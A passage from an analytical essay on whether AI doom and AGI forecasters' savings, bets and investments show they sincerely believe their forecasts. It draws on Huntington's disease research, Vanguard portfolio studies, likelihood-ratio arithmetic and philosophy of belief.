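The model doesn't fit all the findings. The woman in this example would tell herself that she has no chance of carrying the gene until her risk reaches 92%, but most untested people told interviewers that their chance was well above zero. They seem to have made plans based on a different belief from the one they reported. A forecaster could similarly give a sincere AGI forecast but plan their finances around a different belief.

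Waiting may also have been sensible. Huntington's disease gives years of warning, so a healthy 35-year-old at 50% risk can leave her plans alone and change them when symptoms appear. She loses something by waiting, but much less than she would if the disease killed without warning. The same defence would work for a forecaster who expects a long period of visible trouble before doom, but not for one who tells Cowen that the end will come too suddenly for a put option to pay out.

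A companion study, *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012), found that people with a shorter life expectancy because of the gene complete less education and job training. It estimates that a 10% fall in life expectancy reduces college completion by about 4%. Education, like a pension, takes money and effort now and brings benefits over decades, so people do seem to invest less in a future they don't expect to have. But the response is modest. If the estimate held for very large changes, halving someone's life expectancy would make them only about a quarter less likely to finish college.

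In the 2019 paper *YOLO*, the economists Rawley Heimer, Kristian Myrseth and Raphael Schoenle asked a broad sample of Americans about their chances of survival. Young adults greatly overestimated their risk of dying within a few years, while old people overestimated their chances of reaching a very old age. In a standard model of lifetime saving, these beliefs led the young to save too little and the retired to spend their savings too slowly, roughly as real households do. This fits the idea that people who expect to die sooner save less. However, much of the argument depends on the model, and some people who save little may do so for other reasons and happen to be pessimistic about their health.

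### What investors expect and what they own

The section on market positions used a formula for how much of her savings an investor should put into shares. With volatility of 18% a year and a risk aversion of 2, she should add about 15 percentage points to her shareholding for each extra point of annual return she expects from shares. With a risk aversion of 5, she should add about 6 points. So investors who disagree even slightly about the market should hold very different portfolios.

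Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, matched investors' survey answers to anonymised records of their holdings and trades, so the study didn't rely on investors' own accounts of their finances. Every two months, the investment company Vanguard asked a nearly random selection of its American clients what they expected from shares, bonds and the economy. The study used 46,419 responses given between February 2017 and June 2020. The average respondent had more than half a million dollars at Vanguard.

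Giglio and colleagues found that investors who expected a return one percentage point higher over the next year held 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. They describe this as about a tenth of what standard versions of the textbook model predict. Several earlier studies of other investors also found that holdings responded little to expected returns.

Risk aversion can't plausibly account for such a weak link. With 18% volatility, the formula gives 0.7 only if risk aversion is about 44. If a person that cautious had to halve her spending, an extra dollar would become about 18 trillion times as valuable to her.

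The result makes it much harder to infer anything from the fact that worried forecasters don't short the market, because most investors act on their beliefs much less than the textbook formula predicts. In the formula with a risk aversion of 2, an investor who expects 7% from shares and 3% from bonds should sell all her shares if her forecast for shares drops by 4 percentage points. At the rate that Vanguard's clients responded, someone with 60% of her portfolio in shares would have to lower her forecast by about 86 points to sell them all, and even then she wouldn't be short. The 86-point figure shouldn't be taken literally, since the researchers weren't studying people who expected the market to be wiped out.

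Optimists would also be hard to identify from their portfolios. Suppose a forecaster comes to expect an AI boom and raises her forecast for stock returns from 7% to 20% a year. At the measured rate, the portion of her portfolio in stocks would rise by about 9 percentage points, perhaps from 60% to 69%. Plenty of investors hold 69% in stocks because of their age, or because prices have risen since they last rebalanced.

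Giglio and colleagues checked whether careless survey answers explained the weak link between beliefs and portfolios, since such answers would add random error to the measured beliefs and make the link look weaker than it is. They concluded that carelessness wasn't the main explanation. They also found that when an investor became more optimistic from one survey to the next, her portfolio tended to move slightly in the same direction, so her answers did contain information about her beliefs.

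The link between expected returns and shareholdings also varied a great deal among investors. It was stronger among those who were wealthier, traded more often, paid more attention to their accounts and were more confident in their answers. It was also stronger in tax-advantaged retail accounts, which clients hold directly with Vanguard rather than through an employer. An attentive, confident investor who traded often in such an account would respond about three times as strongly as average, raising the portion of the portfolio held in shares by roughly 2 percentage points for each extra percentage point of expected return. The researchers consider that close to the textbook prediction, though it is only a third of what the formula gives with a risk aversion of 5.

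### Old decisions

Changes in Vanguard clients' beliefs barely predicted when they would trade. But when they did trade, their beliefs helped predict whether they bought or sold, and how much. People seem to wait until something else brings them to their accounts before acting on a change of mind.

Inertia of this kind is even stronger in pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k) automatically and letting them opt out. Fewer than half of recent recruits had joined when they had to sign up themselves, but 86% of new recruits took part after the change. Many of them also kept the contribution rate and fund that the company had picked, a combination few earlier employees had chosen.

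The new recruits can't have had very different beliefs about the future from people hired a year or two earlier, yet changing the form alone turned many non-savers into savers. If a forecaster's employer enrolled her automatically, we may learn little from her contributions except that she never opted out.

People neglect their pensions even when the right choice doesn't depend on any forecast. Oster and colleagues cite work by James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian, who looked at American employees old enough to withdraw money from a 401(k) without a penalty. These employees could have contributed, collected their employer's matching payment and taken the money straight out. At the average company in the study, 36% of them failed to collect the full match, losing about 1.6% of their annual pay.

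In the earlier example of someone with $5 million to spend over fifty years, ignoring a 50% chance of doom was as costly as giving up 2.3% of her spending. That is only slightly more than these employees lost by passing up guaranteed money. So a forecaster who puts the chance of doom at 50% could leave her pension alone and still be sincere. But at 99%, as with Bloom's professor, the loss in the same example was 165%, and hardly anybody would neglect a loss that large.

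A critic can partly get around inertia by asking when the forecaster last made a decision about her money. Contributions she set up in 2015 reflect what she believed then, even if she came to expect AGI in 2023. But if she changed jobs last year and chose a high contribution rate on a blank form, she chose it with her current forecast in mind. People who change jobs, inherit money or buy a house have to make new decisions, which should fit their current beliefs better than the ones they left in place.

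### Certainty or an easy choice?

| Group | What they believed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Camping's followers | The world would almost certainly end on a known date | Nearly all preferred $5 now to $500 afterwards |
| Sure carriers of the Huntington's gene | They would develop a fatal disease | Retired and changed their finances more often |
| Untested people at risk of Huntington's | About a 40% chance of carrying the gene | Behaved like people without it |
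| Americans afraid of nuclear war | War was fairly likely, at no particular time | Saved less, though perhaps for other reasons |
| Vanguard clients | Shares would do somewhat better or worse | Changed their shareholdings very slightly |

Camping's followers were nearly certain of their belief, but that may not be the only reason they acted on it more than Vanguard's clients acted on theirs. They also had a much easier decision. Someone stood in front of them with $5 and asked them to choose. They didn't have to remember a password, speak to a broker or overrule an earlier decision. If Vanguard had offered its clients a simple choice between two funds, they might have invested far more closely in line with their beliefs.

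The Huntington's study helps to separate these explanations. Nobody handed either group of participants a ready-made choice, and retiring was presumably about as much trouble for people who were sure they carried the gene as for people who weren't. Yet the people who were sure did it much more often. Certainty therefore seems to matter even when acting on it takes effort. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who choose to find out may be better planners than those who don't, and some of the people who were sure already had symptoms. (Allowing for how severe the symptoms were made no difference.)

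Not everyone who knew they would develop a fatal disease changed their finances. About 38% of all participants' yearly reports mentioned a major financial change. Most participants were unsure whether they carried the gene and behaved like non-carriers, so the figure for non-carriers was probably similar. Among people who were sure they carried the gene, it was probably a little over half, so nearly half of them reported no major change in a typical year. This is less surprising for people with twenty years to plan for than it would be for people with three.

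### Which group do AGI forecasters resemble?

None of these studies sampled AGI forecasters, so any comparison requires judging which differences matter. Bloom's professor is the forecaster most like Camping's followers, because he is nearly certain and gives a period of about ten years, though not a specific day. If he behaves like an untested person at 50% risk, these studies don't explain why. He might say that he, too, prefers not to think about it, but that is less plausible because he was telling a festival audience about it.

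Forecasters who put doom at around 50% have more in common with the untested people at risk of Huntington's. Both groups have a similar chance of dying early and can't tell when the trouble will start. The untested people were sincere and mostly lived normally, so we should expect many sincere forecasters at 50% to do the same. Nate Soares, who gives a figure above 50% and says he stopped saving about ten years ago, seems to have acted more like someone who knows he carries the gene.

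Evan Hubinger's forecast of 10% is lower than the risk of disease facing any untested young person from a Huntington's family, so the investors in the Vanguard study are probably a better comparison for him. Their expectations affected how they invested, but so slightly that the researchers needed thousands of responses to measure the effect.

There are reasons to expect forecasters to respond more strongly than these groups. People who avoid a genetic test are often trying not to know, but forecasters read and write about the danger they predict for a living, so they can't easily keep up the pleasant belief that the model of Oster and colleagues depends on. Many are also numerate, attentive and confident in their views, like the Vanguard clients whose portfolios followed their beliefs most closely.

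But a forecaster can be confident about AI without knowing how it will affect money. The Vanguard survey measured people's expectations of share returns, which bear directly on how many shares to own. A forecast of AGI by 2032 bears directly on a portfolio only once the forecaster has decided what will happen to her afterwards. The followers of the prophecy all agreed on what would happen on 21 May and believed that $500 would be no use to them afterwards.

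Vanguard could come much closer to an answer by adding two questions to its survey: when clients expect AGI, and what they think their savings will be worth afterwards. The researchers could then identify clients who expect AGI much sooner than they did in the previous survey, and see which way they move their money in their next trade.

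## How much weight behaviour deserves against stated probabilities

Suppose a critic learns that a forecaster still pays into her pension. How much this should change his confidence in her sincerity depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a sincere forecaster would keep paying divided by the probability that an insincere one would. If the ratio is 1, the payments are not evidence about her sincerity. The further it is from 1 in either direction, the more he should change his mind.

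Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of sincere forecasters stop saving for retirement and 5% of insincere ones stop for other reasons. A critic who starts out 80% confident that a forecaster is sincere has odds of 4 to 1, which he multiplies by the likelihood ratio.

- If she still saves, the ratio is 70%/95%, or 0.74. The odds fall to 2.9 to 1, and his confidence falls to about 75%.
- If she has stopped, the ratio is 30%/5%, or 6. The odds rise to 24 to 1, and his confidence rises to 96%.

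He learns little from her continued saving, because most sincere forecasters in the example also keep saving. The next table varies only the 30%.

| Share of sincere forecasters who stop saving | Confidence if she still saves | Confidence if she has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 79% | 89% |
| 30% | 75% | 96% |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 90% | 30% | 99% |
| 99% | 4% | 99% |

Continued saving should make the critic think a forecaster is probably insincere only if more than about 76% of sincere forecasters would have stopped. Someone who puts doom at 10% has almost nothing to gain by stopping, so the top rows, where few sincere forecasters stop, fit that case. In theory the bottom rows, where most stop, fit Bloom's professor, who puts doom at 99%, but real people respond less than theory predicts. Even for people who were sure they carried the Huntington's gene, the study's figures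 imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.75 for making no major financial change in a given year, almost the same as in the invented example. By contrast, nearly all the followers of Harold Camping's prophecy acted on it. A fair guess for the professor might be between the 60% and 90% rows. If he still made voluntary pension payments, a critic's confidence in his sincerity should then drop from 80% to between 63% and 30%.

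A critic may also find that the forecaster owns no puts and has turned down a bet. If each of the three observations has a likelihood ratio of 0.74, multiplying the ratios lowers his confidence in her sincerity to 62%. This calculation is valid only if the observations are independent, and they probably aren't, because someone who keeps putting off dealing with her money would fail all three tests for the same reason.

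The 5% can change too, since an insincere forecaster can falsely claim to have stopped saving. If 15% of insincere forecasters make that claim, and 30% of sincere forecasters still do, the ratio drops from 6 to 2, and the claim should raise his confidence only to 89%.

### Ranking the behaviours

A behaviour separates sincere forecasters from insincere ones well if the sincere often do it and the insincere rarely do. Here is a rough ranking of behaviours for forecasts of doom, from best to worst.

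1. Forgone pay. A researcher who privately expects a long life has every reason to take the money, so few insincere people would give up a sum like the $1.7 million that Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. Anger at an employer could still explain it. We learn nothing from people who haven't given up pay, because hardly anyone gets the chance.
2. Spending. Someone who runs down her savings on herself will be poor in old age if she doesn't believe her own forecast. But impatient people also overspend, altruists may not spend on themselves at all, and outsiders rarely see a whole budget.
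3. Pension contributions. Payroll records are exact, but a forecaster can stop paying into a pension and save the same money elsewhere, so stopping costs an insincere person less than spending everything would. Only voluntary, unmatched payments into a locked account are much use as a test.
4. Prepaid bets. The sceptic's money is a loan, and a small bet brings a lot of publicity for its cost. Some people also think betting is a virtue and accept odds that they consider merely fair.
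5. Puts. People who think AI is overrated buy them too. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Skepticism Map*, names both the AI sceptic Michael Burry and the AGI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner as having placed heavy short trades on AI. Not owning puts is weak evidence as well, because most investors barely act on their expectations.
6. AI shares. Optimists who see no danger buy the same shares.

The size of the sacrifice can change how these behaviours rank as evidence. Greg Colbourn's €10,000 bet is better evidence than a small cut in someone's pension contributions. For a forecast of AGI without doom, Nvidia shares bought years ago and bets on economic growth would rank higher.

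### Stated probabilities under the same test

The critic in the example started out 80% confident. Most of that confidence has to come from what the forecaster said, so we should ask how good her words are as evidence.

In another invented example, 200 of 2,000 AI researchers believe there is at least a 20% chance of doom, and 180 of them would say so in public. Of the other 1,800, 45 would say the same without believing it. A listener who hears one of these 225 people give the figure should be 80% confident that the speaker means it. If saying it brought fame or money, so that 180 of the 1,800 would say it without believing it, the listener's confidence should be only 50%. Continued saving lowered that confidence only from 80% to 75%, so a critic may learn more by asking what a forecaster gains from her forecast than by asking about her pension.

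Forecasters can state a probability without risking money, and the rewards can include status, research funding and book sales. The writer Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, asks why journalists trust Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has "an immense personal, financial, and social stake" in investors believing that AGI will arrive soon. Whether Amodei gains from warning of doom is less clear, because such warnings might impress investors but could also bring regulation.

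Sceptics have incentives as well. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* introduces Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and one of the best-known critics of today's AI, as a bestselling author who founded two AI companies. He argues that researchers should abandon large language models, perhaps for an approach called neurosymbolic AI. If he persuaded investors, they might put more money into the kind of AI he favours. DeBoer admits he hopes to "get a little juice" out of offering his wager.

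All of these people may be sincere. Marcus and Amodei may well have chosen their work because of what they already believed. An incentive matters in the calculation only because it makes people who don't hold a view more likely to state it.

Stated probabilities can also mislead when nobody is exaggerating. People round their numbers, so 10% may mean anything from 5% to 15%, or just that the risk is too large to ignore. They also attach conditions that listeners forget. If a forecaster says that AGI would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, and thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI within ten years, her probability of doom in that time is about 36%. A critic who asks whether her pension saving is consistent with a 90% chance of doom is using the wrong figure. Labels can mislead in a similar way. Yglesias complains that optimists call everyone with safety concerns a "doomer" and then wonder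 why these people don't behave as though the world were doomed.

Still, stated probabilities have some advantages over finances. A forecaster can tell us what she expects, when, and how likely it is, while an empty pension could mean that she expects catastrophe, abundance or an inheritance. We can also compare her probability directly with other people's and score it later. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event occurred, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. If people keep such records, a forecaster who exaggerates risks a worse score.

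### Testing the sceptics and the optimists

What a confident sceptic should own depends on what he is sceptical about. If he thinks AI will be useful and harmless, he should have an ordinary pension and shares. Those holdings are weak evidence that he means it, because most people who secretly feared AI would have them too. If we use the invented 30% and 5% again, learning that he still saves should raise our confidence in his sincerity only from 80% to 84%.

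A sceptic who thinks AI shares are in a bubble has more reason to change his investments. Suppose, for illustration, that AI companies make up 40% of an index fund and he expects them to lose half their value. If he keeps $100,000 in that fund, he should expect to lose $20,000 from the AI companies alone. At a minimum, he should move to a fund that excludes them.

Some of these sceptics do act on their views. *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry follows up cryptic AI bubble warning* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes Burry's bearish positions on Nvidia and the software company Palantir. According to Tom's Hardware's *2008 financial crisis prophet bets against the AI bubble*, his firm disclosed that on 30 September 2025 it held these positions as put options.

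Marcus has been more cautious. The Stack's *Subprime AI* reports that he has vowed to short OpenAI if it goes public, which he can't do yet. But *Govern or be governed* (Zuckerman, 2025) recounts that when someone at a conference asked him when the bubble would burst, he answered, "The market can remain irrational longer than you can remain solvent." Worried forecasters give the same reasonable explanation for not shorting, and a critic who accepts it from Marcus should accept it from them.

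People who doubt that AI will soon transform the economy can bet on growth or jobs. Moll and his partner, Andrew Ho, staked $240,000 against explosive growth, and Ho put up $200,000 of it. If they split the winnings in proportion to their stakes, Ho would win $50,000, so the bet makes sense for him as long as he sees less than a 20% chance of such growth. His stake is good evidence that he doesn't expect a boom, but he could still put the chance of one at nearly 20%. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, bet that American unemployment in 2027 would stay below 8%, and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines or their supposed effects.

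In February 2026, deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, a bet that the American economy would still look roughly normal three years later. zeshen, in *zeshen's shortform*, lists some of the terms. For deBoer to win, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and output must be no more than 35% above its February 2026 level, which allows growth of about 10.5% a year. Someone who expects AGI in 2032 could still take deBoer's side. But deBoer needs every condition to hold, including one that no occupational category loses half its jobs. zeshen would back him on the other conditions, but thinks some categories are small enough to lose half their jobs. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) says that Alexander balked at the terms. Given these terms, deBoer's offer and Alexander's reluctance are weak evidence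 of what either man believes.

People rarely ask AI optimists about their pensions, but they should. As the section on theory showed, ordinary saving casts as much doubt on a claim to be nearly certain that AI will soon make money irrelevant as on a claim to be nearly certain of doom.

Among the critics, Caplan has backed his view with a small sum, paying a total of $350 in advance to two people who expect doom. Cowen says less about his own money. In his August 2026 post on Marginal Revolution, he mentions that the trader Victor Niederhoffer thought an investor should never go net short, and adds that his own view "is not so different". That view is consistent with his advice to buy puts while staying long overall, but it fits awkwardly with his claim that forecasters should "in some way or another be short the market".

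TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), a summary of a January interview, describes his strategy as diversified buy-and-hold. By that account, he expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to American growth, which gives him no reason to own anything unusual. But he also expects about six years of roughly 7% inflation within the next ten to fifteen. Compared with 2.5% inflation, that would take a further 23% off the real value of cash or a fixed payment. Someone with that forecast has good reason to borrow at a fixed rate or buy inflation protection, but Cowen was only considering gold and silver, as protection against extreme outcomes. He may have a large fixed-rate mortgage, which would count as one of the "implicit" shorts he mentions in August. But a critic who didn't know about it could apply Cowen's own test and conclude that he doesn't really believe his inflation forecast.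 That conclusion would probably be unfair to him, and it shows how easily the test can give the wrong result.

### Does someone who doesn't act on a forecast believe it?

A forecaster might honestly state a forecast and defend it well, but not let it affect how she lives. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person believes the forecast.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel (2010) imagines Kaipeng, whom the Stoics have convinced that death is not bad. He means it whenever he says it, but he trembles on the battlefield and takes care to stay alive. Schwitzgebel also imagines Ben, who reads that the bridge he drives over to work will close for a month. Ben heads for the bridge anyway the next morning, and again the day after.

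Schwitzgebel favours a dispositional account of belief, in which believing something means being inclined to act, think and feel in certain ways. He quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes the ice is thin. The skater will say so if asked, but he will also skate warily, warn others and shudder at the thought of falling in. Since someone can have some of these inclinations and lack others, Schwitzgebel thinks that Kaipeng and Ben are in between believing and not believing. He adds that a single number often can't describe such a person's confidence, because people can fall short of full belief in many different ways. If he is right, some forecasters may not have one revealed probability.

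Other philosophers want a definite answer. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, introduces the term "alief" for a state more primitive than belief that triggers feelings and behaviour by association. In her view, belief is the part of our minds that responds to evidence, so Kaipeng believes that death isn't bad but has an alief that it is. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues against the general position, which he calls intellectualism, that people whose words and behaviour conflict believe what they say. David Hunter, whom Schwitzgebel also discusses, also opposes intellectualism and says that people can hold beliefs they themselves judge to be false. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the idea that a person's confidence can change sharply with the situation.

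The table applies these views to a forecaster who isn't lying but whose finances conflict with her forecast.

| View | Does she believe her forecast? | Is she sincere? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief follows considered judgement | Yes | Yes, whatever she does with her money |
| Belief follows action | No | No, although she hasn't lied |
| Confidence shifts with the situation | Yes on stage, perhaps not when filling in a pension form | Yes, when she speaks |
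| She is in between | Partly | Neither a plain yes nor a plain no |

A critic can avoid much of this dispute by asking separately whether a forecaster is honest and whether her forecast guides her life. Her finances are direct evidence about the second question but only indirect evidence about the first. If Bloom's professor made normal pension payments, we could say with some confidence that his 99% estimate didn't guide his financial decisions, without knowing whether he was lying to the festival audience.

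Alief, Gendler's term for an automatic response that can conflict with belief, could explain why a forecaster feels uneasy about spending her savings or ticks the usual box on a form without thinking. It poorly explains a contribution rate that she worked out on a spreadsheet. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. They can also explain many forecasters' pension saving. For example, a forecaster who gives AGI a 10% probability can save normally without contradicting her forecast.

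Schwitzgebel also accepts some excuses for not acting on a belief. Someone who believes the ice is thin might not warn the other skaters because he would enjoy watching them fall through, and his silence doesn't count against his belief. But Schwitzgebel says there must be limits, or we could defend any claim about what people believe by excusing every exception. He suggests rejecting an excuse when accepting it would make the claim useless. A forecaster can fairly cite social pressure, her children or the price of puts. If she has a different excuse for every test and can't describe any behaviour her forecast would lead to, her stated belief gives us no information about how she will act.

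### A better test

The 30% and 5% in the first example are invented, because nobody seems to have measured the real figures. A study could measure them by asking people who work in AI, anonymously and every year, how likely they think doom is within ten years, and by collecting their payroll and savings records with their permission. It would then compare the records of people whose estimate rose sharply since the previous year with those of colleagues of similar age, pay and family circumstances whose estimate stayed the same.

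Anonymous participants gain no publicity from exaggerating. Looking at changes in a forecaster's finances removes the effect of lifelong thrift, and comparing her with colleagues removes the effect of a new pension scheme or a bad year for the company. The comparison with colleagues would also help with the 5%, because an insincere forecaster doesn't believe her forecast, so when nobody is watching she should treat her money much as they do.

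If the true figures were 30% and 5%, researchers would need about 35 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the figures were 10% and 5%, they would need about 435 in each group. They should also look for changes of a realistic size. Under the saving rule in the theory section, someone who has a risk aversion of 2 and expects the danger to end after ten years should spend only about a fifth more when her estimate rises from 10% to 39%. A study that counted only people who had emptied their pensions would therefore miss most of those who responded sensibly.

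The researchers should also decide in advance what would count as acting on the forecast. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer as saying he based his wager on measurements such as unemployment because vague terms like AGI let people change the criteria later. Before anyone opens the records, each participant could write down what she thinks money will be worth after AGI and what she would do if her estimate doubled.

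Participants should also say whether they have ever thought about what their forecast means for their finances. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (2025), a psychology paper, argues that earlier theories failed to explain when a particular belief influences behaviour, and gives a central role to the inferences people make from beliefs to actions. A forecaster who has never made that inference may still be sincere, but her sincerity is more doubtful if she has concluded that she should spend more and then changes nothing for five years.

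A study like this would tell us about forecasters as a group. It would be hard to run on one famous person, because her pension stops being private once a critic announces that he will check it. The critic could still ask when her forecast last changed, what she did with her money in the following year, and whether her colleagues did the same.

### Why accuracy is a separate question

Even if we had perfect evidence that Evan Hubinger means his 10% and that a sceptic means their 1%, we couldn't settle their disagreement by looking at their savings. Similarly, everyone in Moll's bet has staked at least $10,000, but one side will lose.

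Waiting to see what happens won't fully settle whose forecast is better either. If humanity survives the next ten years, that outcome will have been 90 times as likely on a forecast of 10% as on the professor's 99%, which will be strong evidence against his forecast. But it will have been only 1.1 times as likely on the sceptic's 1% as on Hubinger's 10%. To tell which of those two is the better forecaster, we need their predictions about many smaller events that happen sooner.

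Even these can be hard to score. DeBoer criticises Amodei for predicting that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and says that six months after that deadline, no serious person thought AI wrote even half. Anthropic has since said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure is one company's report about itself and doesn't make Amodei's date right, but it suggests that he was less wrong about the direction than deBoer thought.

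Investment returns are an even noisier record. Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, lost $35 billion in two weeks of July 2026, according to Cowen. A fund's results depend on timing, prices and how much it borrows, so neither the fund's earlier profits nor this loss is much evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027.

A forecaster with an excellent record on AI progress may still be wrong about whether advanced AI would kill people, because that depends on different facts. Nobody has a record of correct extinction forecasts, so a listener has to judge the arguments about how such systems would behave and whether people could control them.
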